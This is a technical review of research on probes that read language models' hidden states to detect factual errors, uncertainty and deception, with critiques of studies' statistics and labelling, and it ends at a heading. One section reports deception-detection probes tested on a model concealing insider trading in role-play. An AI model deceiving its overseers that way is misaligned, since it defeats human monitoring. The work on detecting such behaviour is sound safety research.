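In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) gave 500 trivia questions to seven models with between 117 million and 7 billion parameters. They counted positions from the start of the response, so position 0 is the last prompt token and positions 1 to 4 are the first four response tokens. The table shows AUROCs for the probes at each position and for a simple alternative, the model's output confidence, which combines the probabilities of the tokens it generated.

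| Model | Probe, position 0 | Probe, position 4 | Probe, best of 0–4 | Output confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.619 | 0.633 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.481 | 0.551 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.631 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.658 | 0.592 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.603 | 0.604 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.630 | 0.601 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

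The researchers conclude that errors are most detectable at position 0 in models above about 1 billion parameters. AUROC falls between positions 0 and 4 in three of those four models but stays flat in Pythia-6.9B. In all seven models, the best AUROC over positions 0 to 4 is higher than the value at either end. Either AUROC peaks at positions 1 to 3, which would contradict the claim about position 0, or the best values and the end values come from different layers.

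The statistical evidence for the fall is also weaker than the researchers suggest. They compared positions 0 and 4 in each model and got p-values of 0.012 for Pythia-1.4B, 0.038 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.054 for GPT-2 XL, with much larger values for the rest. They write that the Pythia-1.4B result remains significant after a Holm correction, which adjusts for running several tests. But with seven tests, Holm's method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/7, or about 0.0071, so none of the results remains significant. Each test also uses only five differences, one for each fold of the data, and the folds share most of their training examples.

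A real fall from position 0 to position 4 would still be compatible with a peak at the answer, because position 4 may come after the answer in a short response and before the answer in a longer one, in the dip that Orgad and colleagues found.

Output confidence beats the best probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. Roy and colleagues' text and table give different sizes for the gap, though output confidence is ahead in both. The text reports a gap of 0.157 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.087 for Qwen2.5-7B, but the AUROCs in the table give 0.101 and 0.081. The larger Pythia figure would be right if they had used the probe at position 4, but none of their published AUROCs for Qwen produces 0.087.

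Their probes may have had too little data. Each had about 400 training questions, whereas Orgad and colleagues used 10,000 for most datasets and got higher AUROCs. Even with that much data, a probe doesn't always beat the output probabilities. On trivia with base Mistral, the lowest probability of any token in the exact answer gave an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.84 for the probe. But these probabilities require a response, so they can't replace a probe at position 0.

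Roy and colleagues' claim that models below 400 million parameters carry no signal also seems too strong, since the best probe for GPT-2 Small (0.677) did slightly better than the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B (0.671). The smallest models answered so few questions correctly that their results are noisy. Pythia-160M got 9.6% right, or about 48 of the 500.

The same study tested whether the probe's direction could correct errors. The researchers took the difference between the average states for wrong and right answers and added multiples of it to the hidden state at position 0, in one layer. They tried three positive and three negative multiples. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model and multiple.

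They suggest that the direction may only accompany errors without causing them, or that a change at a single position and layer may be too crude. A third possibility is that the direction reflects whether the model has learned the answer, in which case reversing it wouldn't supply the missing fact. A model that has never learned Australia's capital won't produce "Canberra" just because its hidden state now resembles those for questions it can answer. At best, steering might help with questions where the model has learned the right answer but ranks another higher. It would also help to know how often steering changed the answer at all, since a change too weak to affect the output would give the same 0%.

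### Semantic entropy probes

An older line of work trains probes to predict the model's uncertainty instead of its errors. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, used semantic entropy as the label, which measures how much a model's answers to one question differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those that implied each other. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

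H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Six answers of "Canberra", three of "Sydney" and one of "Melbourne" give an entropy of about 0.90, using natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are all "Canberra" or all "Sydney".

The researchers split the entropies into high and low and trained linear probes to predict which group a question belonged to. They used hidden states from the last prompt token and from the last response token before the end-of-sequence marker. They concluded that hidden states capture semantic entropy even before the model generates anything. When used to detect wrong answers, these probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but they did worse than sampling several answers and measuring the entropy directly.

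This is good evidence for an early signal, but the signal is about the question, because every answer to a question gets the same label, whether the answer is right or wrong. The label also misses consistent errors, such as the ten answers of "Sydney".

Kossen and colleagues argue that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, so it should be easier to read from the model's hidden states than truth, which depends on facts outside the model. That could explain why probes trained on uncertainty labels transfer better to new tasks.

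### Before the answer and at its end

Several 2026 studies compare only two positions, the last prompt token and the end of the answer. Singh (2026), in *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?*, gave three models questions, each with a passage containing the answer. On 1,190 English questions, the AUROC rose from 0.769 before the answer to 0.811 at its end in Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.755 to 0.894 in Mistral-7B, and from 0.771 to 0.837 in Qwen2.5-7B.

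Some of that rise may come from how Singh labelled the answers. An answer counted as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer, so a wordy but correct answer could count as wrong. The hidden state at the end of the answer may reflect the answer's length, which a probe could use to predict the label. A probe at the end of the prompt has less direct access to that length.

The AUROCs were higher for Hindi questions and for a synthetic mix of Hindi and English, between 0.89 and 0.99 across both positions. These scores are less reliable because the models rarely answered correctly. Mistral answered only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions correctly, so a handful of easy cases can change the result a lot.

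*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* shows that the probing method can matter as much as the position. PEP adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input and trains them together with the probe. Its probes, applied before the answer, beat ordinary linear probes applied at the end of the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. The added vectors change the hidden states, and only one side of the comparison had them, so the result isn't evidence that the early position holds more information. But it does suggest that an ordinary probe can underestimate what is available before the answer.

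*DRIFT* (2026) tested the positions in between by training one detector on complete answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, then applying it to only the first part of each answer. With Qwen2.5-7B, the AUROC rose steadily as the detector received more of the answer, but it gained only 4.9 points between 5% and 100% of the tokens. Most of what the detector could use was therefore available in the first 5% of tokens. The true gain may be even smaller, because a detector trained only on complete answers is at a disadvantage with partial ones. Training a separate detector for each length, as in a sweep, would remove that disadvantage.

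Probes can also perform poorly at the end of a response. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on an "observer" model that reads responses written by other models and checks them against source documents. At the second-to-last response token, the AUROC was between 0.632 and 0.703. Averaging the hidden states over the whole response raised it to between 0.879 and 0.894. An unsupported claim can occur anywhere in a long response, and the hidden state at the end may retain little evidence of it.

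At the last prompt token, the observer's AUROC was only 0.522 to 0.524. The observer has processed the documents and the question by then, but not the response, and its hidden state can't contain information about what a different model has learned. The model that writes the answer could therefore still have a strong early signal.

Early results of this kind depend on reading the hidden state at the right position. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a probe that compares the hidden states just before and just after the answer token, and warns that the "before" state already encodes the answer's text. With causal attention, this can happen only if the answer also appears earlier in the input or the hidden state was read at the wrong position. Researchers who feed finished answers back through a model should check for both problems.

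### Question difficulty or a particular error

Differences in difficulty can produce a high AUROC on their own. Suppose a model samples its answers and fails 90% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that knows only which half a question belongs to would have an AUROC of 0.90:

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The first term is the chance that the wrong answer comes from the hard half and the right answer from the easy half. The second is half the chance of a tie. Orgad and colleagues report end-of-question AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.77 on trivia, so question difficulty alone could account for them.

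Their results also provide some evidence that it does. They tested HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions, with and without documents that help answer them. If the early signal mostly reflects missing knowledge, it should weaken when the prompt supplies that knowledge.

| Model | End of question, no documents | End of question, with documents | Exact answer, no documents | Exact answer, with documents |
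|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Llama3-8b | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.76 |

In all four models, the documents reduce the AUROC by 16 to 18 points at the end of the question, but by only 4 to 10 at the exact answer. The missing-knowledge explanation predicts this difference, but the result isn't conclusive because the documents also change which questions the models get wrong. On Natural Questions, another dataset with supporting text, the end-of-question AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.85, so errors can be predictable early even when the prompt contains the answer. The text may be hard to use in some cases, which would be another form of question difficulty.

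Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained probes to identify different patterns of error from the hidden states of one further answer. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Scattered answers suggest that the model doesn't know, while a repeated wrong answer is closer to a false belief, so on trivia the probes detected ignorance better than firm mistakes.

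On arithmetic and Winobias, probes identified consistent errors much better, mostly with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.91. Winobias questions have only two possible answers, so the model gets nearly every question either consistently right or consistently wrong, and a probe that can identify one group can also identify the other. The arithmetic result is harder to dismiss, but neither result shows that the signal was present before the answer.

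The control described earlier, which samples several answers to the same question, can test only signals that appear later in the response. Orgad and colleagues chose among sampled answers with a probe that read the last exact answer token, so the probe's success supports a signal at the answer but doesn't explain the early signal.

A more direct test of the early signal would compare questions that the model always gets right with questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy is zero in both groups, so a probe that detects only uncertainty should do no better than chance. If a probe at the end of the prompt could still separate the groups on topics not used in its training, it would be detecting something more than uncertainty. New topics are needed because the probe could otherwise succeed by learning which subjects attract misconceptions.

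A second design would match questions by the model's failure rate. A researcher could collect questions that the model gets wrong in about half of its sampled answers, then test whether the probe predicts if the most probable answer is right. The failure rate is about the same for every question, so it can't explain why the probe succeeds. This works only if the tested answer is decoded greedily, since sampling would make the outcome random.

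It would also be useful to test whether a probe can predict which wrong answer a model is about to give, for example on a multiple-choice question. Success would show that the hidden state holds a specific plan before the response begins. It wouldn't show that the model represents the planned answer as false, since a hidden state can encode "Sydney" without encoding that Sydney is the wrong answer. A study would need to find both the plan and a representation of it as false to establish an early signal about a particular error.

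A simpler check is to predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states at the end of the same question. If the second model's states predicted the errors just as well, the probe would probably be detecting questions that are hard for models in general. If the first model's own states predicted them better, the signal would include something specific to that model, although this could still be a gap in its knowledge.

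## Probes trained on whole answers and read token by token

Researchers often train a probe with one label per statement and then run it on every token of a new answer. Most of those tokens have a kind of hidden state that wasn't in the training data. If training used only the full stop at the end of each statement, the probe was never penalised for giving "the" or "city" a high score. Its scores across the answer may be flat, jumpy or high from the first word, and none of these patterns is good evidence of where the model represents an error.

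### What whole-answer training leaves open

A linear probe trained on final full stops can give misleading scores at other tokens. Suppose that w·h averages 5 at the full stop of a false statement and 3 at the full stop of a true one. Training then sets b to about −4, so false statements score about 1 and true ones about −1. Suppose also that w·h averages 7 at nouns in both true and false statements, because nouns and full stops have different hidden states for reasons unrelated to truth. Nouns then score about 3, which the sigmoid turns into a 0.95 probability of falsehood. The statement therefore seems to be false from the first noun onward, even when it is true.

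A probe trained on the mean hidden state has a different problem. Its score for an answer is the mean of its raw token scores, so training constrains only that mean. A ten-token answer with one token at 10 and nine at 0 has the same mean as an answer with every token at 1, and so the same training loss for a given label. Averaging also favours features that are present at every token, such as topic or tone. If only one token in 100 is informative, averaging divides its contribution by 100.

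Some researchers instead copy the answer's label to each of its tokens. In the Sydney answer, "The" and "coast" are then both labeled false, and training rewards the probe for scoring high on them. When right and wrong answers to the same prompt open with the same words, the hidden states match but the labels conflict. The ideal score there is the share of those answers that are wrong. If 40% of the training answers that begin "The capital is" are false, the ideal score at "is" is 0.4. A signal spread across many tokens may therefore mean only that this kind of probe learned what it was trained to do.

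### Honesty and deception traces

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) helped to popularise token-by-token readouts in *Representation Engineering*. They compared a model's hidden states under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, extracted a direction from the differences, and scored the tokens of new responses along it. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) built on this in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They trained one probe on similar contrasting instructions and another on responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They tested the probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings such as concealing insider trading, and averaged the token scores to score each response. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999.

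Those figures are for whole responses. A response can have a high average score because every token scores fairly high or because some score very high and others low, so the AUROC doesn't support a claim about any particular token.

The target is also deception, not factual error, so an honest mistake should get a low score. In the training data with contrasting instructions, the instruction to deceive comes before the response, so every hidden state in the response can carry information about it. Uniformly high token scores would then be correct, since the model is following a deceptive instruction throughout, but they wouldn't show which word is false.

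### Confident scores before any claim

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue against relying on the last token for factual statements too. In "Boston is in the US.", a last-token probe depends on the model carrying what it computed at "US" forward to the full stop, which isn't guaranteed. They prefer to read the hidden states where the claim becomes complete, so they split each statement into an opening that isn't yet true or false ("The city of Riga is in") and the words that complete it ("Latvia."). A good probe shouldn't classify the opening as either true or false.

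The researchers tested 16 open models of roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Besides true and false statements, each dataset includes statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." No model could have learned whether these are true, so the researchers label them "neither".

One of their probes uses the difference between the average last-token states of true and false statements, much as Marks and Tegmark did. The researchers used conformal prediction to let the probe abstain. This method sets the probe's thresholds on held-out statements so that the accepted labels include the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. The researchers then applied the probe to every token of some example texts, using layer 13 of Llama-3-8B.

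The probe gave confident labels to words such as "the", "city" and "of" before the text had claimed anything. In one example, more text ending in a question mark followed a false statement. The probe correctly classified the statement as false at its full stop, with a probability of falsehood of 0.61, but that probability was only 0.05 at the question mark. The probe also gave confident scores to some tokens in a text that made no factual claim.

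The option to abstain was meant to prevent this, but the 90% guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the held-out ones. A probe calibrated on the ends of complete statements has no such guarantee when it is read at the token "city" or at the end of a question.

These examples come from one layer of one model. The researchers also measured the effect across all 16 models and three datasets. They applied each last-token probe to every token of a statement and chose the class with the highest score at any token. Performance was substantially worse than with the last token alone. Under this rule, one stray score can decide the label, so the drop shows that extreme scores at the wrong tokens are common enough to hurt performance, but not that the probes misclassify the typical token.

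The results also suggest that the last token usually contains the truth signal in statements this short. A three-class probe trained on last tokens performed about as well on them as the researchers' method, which did about as well on the last token alone as on the whole statement. So their argument works better as a warning about longer or messier text than as a description of these datasets.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, conclude that when two answers share an ending, it dominates the hidden state at the last token. They collected 491 pairs of answers that end in the same four words but disagree on the fact, such as "Heath Ledger played the role in the film" and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film". In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two last-token hidden states in a pair had an average cosine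 similarity of 0.869, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way.

That is a problem for methods that compare whole hidden states, but less so for a linear probe, which needs only one direction that separates right answers from wrong ones, however similar the vectors are otherwise. A similarity of 0.869 corresponds to an angle of about 30 degrees, which is easily large enough to allow a consistent difference between the two.

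Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a binary probe puts everything on one scale, so a score near 0.5 could mean that the model is unsure or that the words make no claim yet. They trained separate probes for true, false and "neither" statements. At the opening of a statement, the true and false probes should both score low. The directions for true and false also weren't exact opposites, so a falling truth score doesn't necessarily mean a rising falsehood score.

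### Choosing tokens without token labels

Multiple-instance learning can learn which tokens matter even with only one label per answer. It treats each answer as a bag of tokens. For a probe that detects falsehood, a false answer is a positive bag, in which at least one token should carry the signal, and any other answer is a negative bag, in which no token should carry it.

Suppose the training set contains "The capital is Canberra" and "The capital is Sydney", both after the same question about Australia. The hidden states at "The", "capital" and "is" are identical in the two answers. Training lowers their scores in the negative bag, and therefore in the positive bag too. Only "Sydney" and the tokens after it can raise the positive bag's score. If another negative bag is "The largest city is Sydney", a probe that only detects the word "Sydney" will wrongly give that bag a high score. Over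 many answers, high scores should remain only at tokens whose hidden states distinguish false answers from the rest.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call their version sAwMIL, for sparse-aware multiple-instance learning. It trains a linear probe in three stages.

**Fit a probe to bags.** Every token in a negative bag should score −1 or lower, and the method penalises exceptions. For a positive bag, it constrains only the average. If one of n tokens scores 1 and the others score −1, the average is

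(1 − (n − 1))/n = (2 − n)/n

The method requires at least this average, which is −0.8 for a ten-token statement. Ten tokens that each score −0.8 would also meet this requirement, so this stage doesn't force the signal to be concentrated in one place.

To relabel the tokens, the method scores all tokens from all positive bags and keeps the highest-scoring fraction, η. With 100 statements of ten tokens each and η = 0.1, it keeps 100 of the 1,000 tokens, and some statements may have none. A kept token gets a positive label only if it is also part of the words that complete the claim. All other tokens get a negative label.

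**Train on the new labels.** The method discards the bags and fits an ordinary linear classifier to the relabelled tokens.

On the example texts, the sAwMIL probes classified the openings as neither true nor false and responded only to the words that completed the claims. This is only limited evidence that the probes learned to locate claims, because the relabelling stage used information about which words complete them. The lack of response to the text that made no claim is better evidence, since the datasets contain only simple statements and training never included such a text. The algorithm that sAwMIL extends doesn't use information about where a claim is completed, so running it on the same statements would show how much of the localisation comes from whole-answer labels alone.

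The example texts also come from the city dataset, where the probes seem to have learned the most specialised signal. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for random guessing. sAwMIL probes trained on cities averaged 0.63 on the other two datasets, compared with 0.76 for probes trained on medicines and 0.81 for those trained on word meanings.

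### HaMI and the top-scoring tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, use whole-answer labels without telling the detector where the answer is. Their method, HaMI, scores each token with a small two-layer neural network, so it isn't a linear probe. It then selects the highest-scoring tokens in each response. For a response of l tokens, the number selected is

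k = ⌊0.1 × l⌋ + 1

where the brackets mean rounding down, so a ten-token response has two selected tokens. Training compares the average score of the selected tokens in a wrong response, A⁺, with the average in a right response, A⁻:

loss = 1 − A⁺ + A⁻

If the top two tokens in a wrong answer score 0.9 and 0.7, and the top two in a right answer score 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4. Training reduces the loss by raising the first pair of scores and lowering the second. The network then scores every token again, and different tokens may make the top two. If a type of token scores high in both right and wrong answers, training pushes its score both up and down, so tokens that distinguish wrong answers from right ones tend to replace it.

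HaMI also adds the squared difference between neighbouring tokens' scores to the loss. A jump from 0.1 to 0.9 in one step adds 0.64 to this penalty, while two steps of 0.4, with an intermediate token at 0.5, add only 0.32 in total. The penalty therefore favours a broad hump over a sharp spike, and it partly determines the width of a peak in a HaMI trace.

The method also assumes that errors are local. It selects about a tenth of the tokens even if every token in a wrong response carries the same signal. Finding a few high-scoring tokens with HaMI is therefore not evidence that the signal is concentrated in them.

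Niu and colleagues compared HaMI with detectors that read a fixed token, using two question sets and two models. On average, HaMI's AUROC was about 2 points higher than that of the detector reading the last token, 4 points higher than with the second-last token and 6 points higher than with the first. The responses averaged only 10 to 17.5 tokens, so the last token was usually close to the answer.

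HaMI also samples several answers to each question and multiplies all the hidden states in a response by a factor that depends on how many of the answers agree with it. On trivia with Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the AUROC from 0.854 to 0.897, while choosing tokens adaptively instead of reading the last one added only 0.007. The factor is the same for every token in a response, so it can't help locate an error.

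Niu and colleagues show where HaMI's scores are highest in only two responses, one wrong and one right. In both, the highest-scoring tokens were in or near the answer, and the top scores were much higher in the wrong response, as they should be. The paper doesn't compare the selected tokens with labelled error spans, so HaMI's AUROCs show that it can identify wrong responses but not that it can locate the wrong words.

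Fujikawa and Sato (2026), in *Max-pooling Network Revisited*, retested HaMI without the agreement factor. Across four sets of short questions and three models, HaMI's average AUROC was 0.857, against 0.854 for a last-token probe of the kind Orgad and colleagues used. Selecting tokens adaptively therefore brought almost no benefit on average for short answers. HaMI was ahead on Mistral-Nemo-12B but behind on Llama-3.3-70B.

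The difference was larger for long answers. The table gives AUROCs for responses of up to 1,024 tokens to prompts from LongFact, a dataset designed to elicit detailed factual text.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token probe | 0.748 | 0.669 | 0.720 |
| HaMI, no agreement factor | 0.818 | 0.716 | 0.783 |
| Mean pooling | 0.851 | 0.728 | 0.742 |
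| Max pooling | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.788 |

In the two pooling methods, a small network turns each token's hidden state into 256 features. Mean pooling averages each feature over the response, and max pooling takes its highest value. Both methods beat the last-token probe in all three models, and mean pooling also beat HaMI in two of them. A detector that uses the whole response can therefore do well without singling out a few tokens. Max pooling's lead over mean pooling is more suggestive of local evidence, because averaging would dilute a feature that appears at only a few tokens.

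But max pooling doesn't produce a trace. One feature may peak at token 12 and another at token 340, and the detector combines them into a single score for the response. Fujikawa and Sato leave locating errors within claims to future work.

These long-answer results are also less certain than those for short questions. GPT-5 mini labelled the responses from its own knowledge, without reference answers. At the 1,024-token limit, the training sets for the two larger models contained only 69 and 35 responses with errors.

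### Finding the answer without finding the error

Hoche and colleagues report the clearest measurement of how well training on whole answers can locate something within an answer. Their method uses a separate text encoder that turns a question and an answer into a single vector. It doesn't read the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer.

They trained the encoder on answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave to 1,720 questions. Each training example has two correct answers and one incorrect answer to the same question. Let a, p and n be the vectors for the first correct answer, the second correct answer and the incorrect one, each scaled to length 1. The loss is

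max(0, a·n − a·p + 0.2)

The loss is zero when the first correct answer is at least 0.2 more similar to the second correct answer than to the incorrect one. The encoder never receives a label for an individual token.

A probe trained on whole answers can still learn which tokens matter because it averages the vectors of all the tokens, so tokens with longer vectors have more influence on the result. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" and "The capital of France is Madrid" differ in one word. Giving "Paris" and "Madrid" long vectors and the shared words short ones helps the probe separate the two sentences. Hoche and colleagues use each token's share of the total vector length as its weight.

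The weights were tested on 232 correct responses from Mistral-7B to trivia questions. Each response contained exactly one of the accepted answers word for word. The highest-weighted token was inside that answer in 167 responses (72%), whereas a token chosen at random would have been inside it 3.9% of the time. This is strong evidence that labels for whole responses can teach an encoder where the answer is.

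These weights are not evidence that the encoder can find errors. All 232 responses were correct, so the highest-weighted token in each was usually part of a right answer. The weights in a response also add up to 1, so some token always has the highest weight, whether or not anything is wrong. If the question were about Australia's capital, "Canberra" in a correct answer and "Sydney" in an incorrect one could each get a weight of 0.6.

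The encoder is trained to measure whether two answers agree, which does little to train it to distinguish true answers from false ones. It scores a repeated mistake much like a repeated fact, which is appropriate for measuring agreement. In an example from the paper, it gave a similarity of 0.975 to two sentences naming Paris as the capital of France, and 0.980 to two sentences naming Madrid.

The weights can still help a method that has its own signal of error. Hoche and colleagues took the model's uncertainty about each token and used the weights to emphasise tokens in the answer. Across 18 combinations of model and dataset, the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers rose from 0.640 to 0.678, but on the multi-step questions in HotpotQA, the average fell from 0.738 to 0.699.

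The encoder's weights also can't show when a signal appears during generation. The encoder starts from sentence-T5, which reads text in both directions, so its vector for an early word can depend on later ones. A high weight on the first word of an answer therefore doesn't mean the generating model represented anything at that point.

### Three explanations of a diffuse trace

If a probe trained on whole answers gives high scores across an entire response, its direction may be poor, it may be applied far from the positions it was trained on, or the model may really represent the property at every token.

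A poor direction tracks something that correlates with falsehood in the training set, such as topic or sentence style. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad favour this explanation for the mean-difference probe. Even at the last token, where it was trained, the probe often confidently labelled statements about invented things as true or false. The researchers also shifted hidden states along several probes' directions just before the word that completes the claim, and measured how much more this affected the correct word than a random one. On a standardised scale, the effect was 0.155 for the mean-difference direction and 0.439 for sAwMIL's. The mislabelling is weaker evidence than the result of shifting hidden states, because a probe trained only on true and false statements might separate those two classes well and still misclassify statements that are neither.

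A shift in position better explains the results of the three-class probe trained on last tokens. The probe did well at the last token and worse when the researchers used every token, as it should if a useful direction is applied to unfamiliar hidden states. The invented example with nouns at 0.95 is an extreme case. Subtracting the average score of the same type of token in correct answers easily corrects a fixed offset of that kind, but it won't help if the direction itself changes between positions. Longer texts may shift the hidden states further, but Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad didn't test conversations with several turns.

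The model might also represent the property throughout the response. A deceptive instruction in the prompt or a question that is hard for the model could cause this. If the model instead represents whether the text so far is false, as Ravfogel and colleagues propose, the scores would be high only from the error onward.

Two checks with the original probe would help to separate these explanations. Both compare wrong answers with right ones.

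| Check | Poor direction | Shift in position | Property present throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC at the training position, on new topics | Low | High | High |
| AUROC at other positions, within one token type | Low | Low, unless only the offset changed | High |

Because the second check compares only tokens of the same type, an offset that affects all nouns equally drops out.

If the original probe fails at a position but a new one trained there succeeds, the information is present along a different direction. If the new probe fails too, the high scores in the original trace were probably unrelated to the error.

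A high AUROC at every position would not show which property the probe tracks. Sampling right and wrong answers to the same question would also help identify it. Once the wording of the two groups diverges, their scores should separate and stay apart if the probe tracks falsehood in the text, but remain alike if it tracks only the question's difficulty.

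## Probes trained on labelled wrong tokens

If researchers label every token during training, a linear probe can learn to score the wrong word high and its neighbours low. Its traces are much easier to read than those of a probe trained on whole answers. But because the probe was trained to peak at the wrong word, a peak there is weaker evidence about where the model itself represents an error.

### Four ways to label the same answers

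An informal experiment from April 2025 shows how much the labels matter. It used layer 12 of Qwen2.5-0.5B and about 500 questions, each with a right and a wrong answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the questions and answers. In one pair, both answers start with "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is", but the right one ends with "Paris" and the wrong one with "London".

A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, then marked the tokens that made the wrong answers false. The researcher gave it about 150 wrong answers and discarded those in which it skipped tokens (around 10%) or marked nothing as wrong (around 30%), which left about 100. Every token in a right answer got the label 0.

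| Hidden states used in training | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over the answer | One per answer | Classified answers well, but the trace didn't pick out the wrong words |
| Last token only | One per answer | Classified answers about as well, with a diffuse trace |
| Every token | The answer's label, copied to each token | Classified poorly |
| Every token | A separate label for each token | Marked mostly the wrong words |

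The copied labels were bound to cause trouble, because they conflict wherever a right and a wrong answer open with the same words.

The mean-trained probe's trace did not help locate the error, because its highest score fell on the same token in both answers of a pair. Relaxing the penalty on large weights made the heatmap sharper, but the tokens that stood out were still not the ones that made the answer false. The token-labelled probe scored high on the words that made an answer false and low on most tokens in correct answers. These low scores matter because a probe that merely detected answer words would have marked the correct "Paris" as well as the incorrect "London".

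The token-labelled probe also classified whole statements better than the mean-trained probe, although it had 114 training and test statements compared with more than 600 for the other. The two probes had different test sets, so some of the gap could be due to chance.

These results illustrate more than they measure. The researcher chose the penalty on the same data used for testing. When picking five pairs to show, the researcher also skipped the first few examples because they contained names split into several tokens. The probe did badly on such names, and their labels were inconsistent. If Haiku marks only "Syd" in one answer and both "Syd" and "ney" in another, the probe gets conflicting training labels for "ney". The probe also raised some false alarms on numbers, and it mostly failed to transfer to a few statements that weren't in question-and-answer form.

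The researcher suggested shifting all the labels by one token as a check, but didn't run it. Shifting them back would reveal little, since the hidden states before the edited word are the same in both answers. Shifting them forward would be more useful, because if a probe could learn to mark the word after the error just as well, the peak's position would come from the labels rather than from anything special about the hidden state at the wrong word. For this test, answers that end with the wrong word would need extra text after it.

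Text that Qwen didn't write creates two further problems. First, Qwen might assign a low probability to "London" after "the capital of France is", and the probe might be detecting that low probability instead of the error. Second, whether a word is wrong can depend on what follows it. In "The human heart has two chambers", "two" isn't an error until "chambers" appears, since the sentence could have continued with "atria". Causal attention prevents the hidden state at "two" from including the later word, so the probe may be unable to detect an error labelled there.

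### Web-checked labels for long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained token-level probes at a much larger scale, on language models' answers to ordinary requests for information. The prompts asked for details about specialist topics, famous people and court cases, and some asked for citations. The two main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, each wrote 8,000 long answers for training. Short trivia answers and text from three other models brought the training set to about 25,000 responses.

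Claude 4 Sonnet checked each entity on the web and could also answer that it had insufficient information. The researchers counted those entities as wrong, so an obscure but true fact can get the same label as an invented one.

To check the labels, a person searched the web independently and agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. With so few entities, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In the test with planted errors, the pipeline caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of unchanged entities. It correctly labelled every planted error it extracted, so the errors it missed were ones it never extracted. Training treats these as ordinary text with the label 0.

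The false alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose 20 of the 100 entities in an answer are wrong. At the rates from the planted-error test, the pipeline would flag about 16 of the wrong entities and 13 of the right ones, so nearly half of its "wrong" labels would be mistaken. The rates on natural text may differ, but a probe trained on such labels could partly learn which facts are hard to verify online.

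Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, relabelled 224 of the test responses. The probes' AUROCs rose by about 0.01, so the results don't depend much on which of the two models did the labelling. But the two models come from the same developer and could share mistakes.

### The span-maximum loss

If only the year is wrong in the marked span "born in 2002", a loss that treats every token separately rewards high scores on "born" and "in" as well as on the digits. Obeso and colleagues therefore combined a token loss with a span-maximum loss, which looks only at the highest score in each span:

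loss = (1 − ω) × Σ_i w_i CE(y_i, p_i) + ω × Σ_s CE(y_s, max p_i for i in s)

The first sum runs over all tokens and the second over all marked spans. The label y is 1 for wrong and 0 for right, and p_i is the probe's probability at token i. CE is the cross-entropy, which is −log p if the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) if it is 0. The weight w_i is 10 for tokens inside any marked entity, whether the entity is right or wrong, and 1 elsewhere. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, so the token loss dominates early and the span loss dominates late.

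Suppose the probe gives the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the date is wrong. Before weighting, the token loss is

2.30 + 2.30 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 6.32

Almost all of the per-token loss comes from the three low scores, so training pushes them up. The span loss is only 0.11, because one token already has a high score. If a supported date got the same four scores, the span loss would be −log(1 − 0.9) = 2.30, and training would push down the score at "02".

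This sharpens the peak because one high-scoring token is enough to give a wrong span a high score, while a supported span scores low only if all its tokens do. For example, the words "born in" come before both right and wrong years. Once the scores in a wrong span peak at the year, training stops raising the scores of those words, but it still lowers them whenever one is the highest in a supported span. High scores should therefore remain mainly on tokens whose hidden states distinguish wrong entities from right ones.

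The width of the peak therefore depends partly on the choice of loss. When ω reaches 1, the first sum also disappears, so the loss no longer penalizes high scores on words outside the marked entities. The probe then has to retain what it learned about those words earlier in training, without further correction.

### Detection results and unscored words

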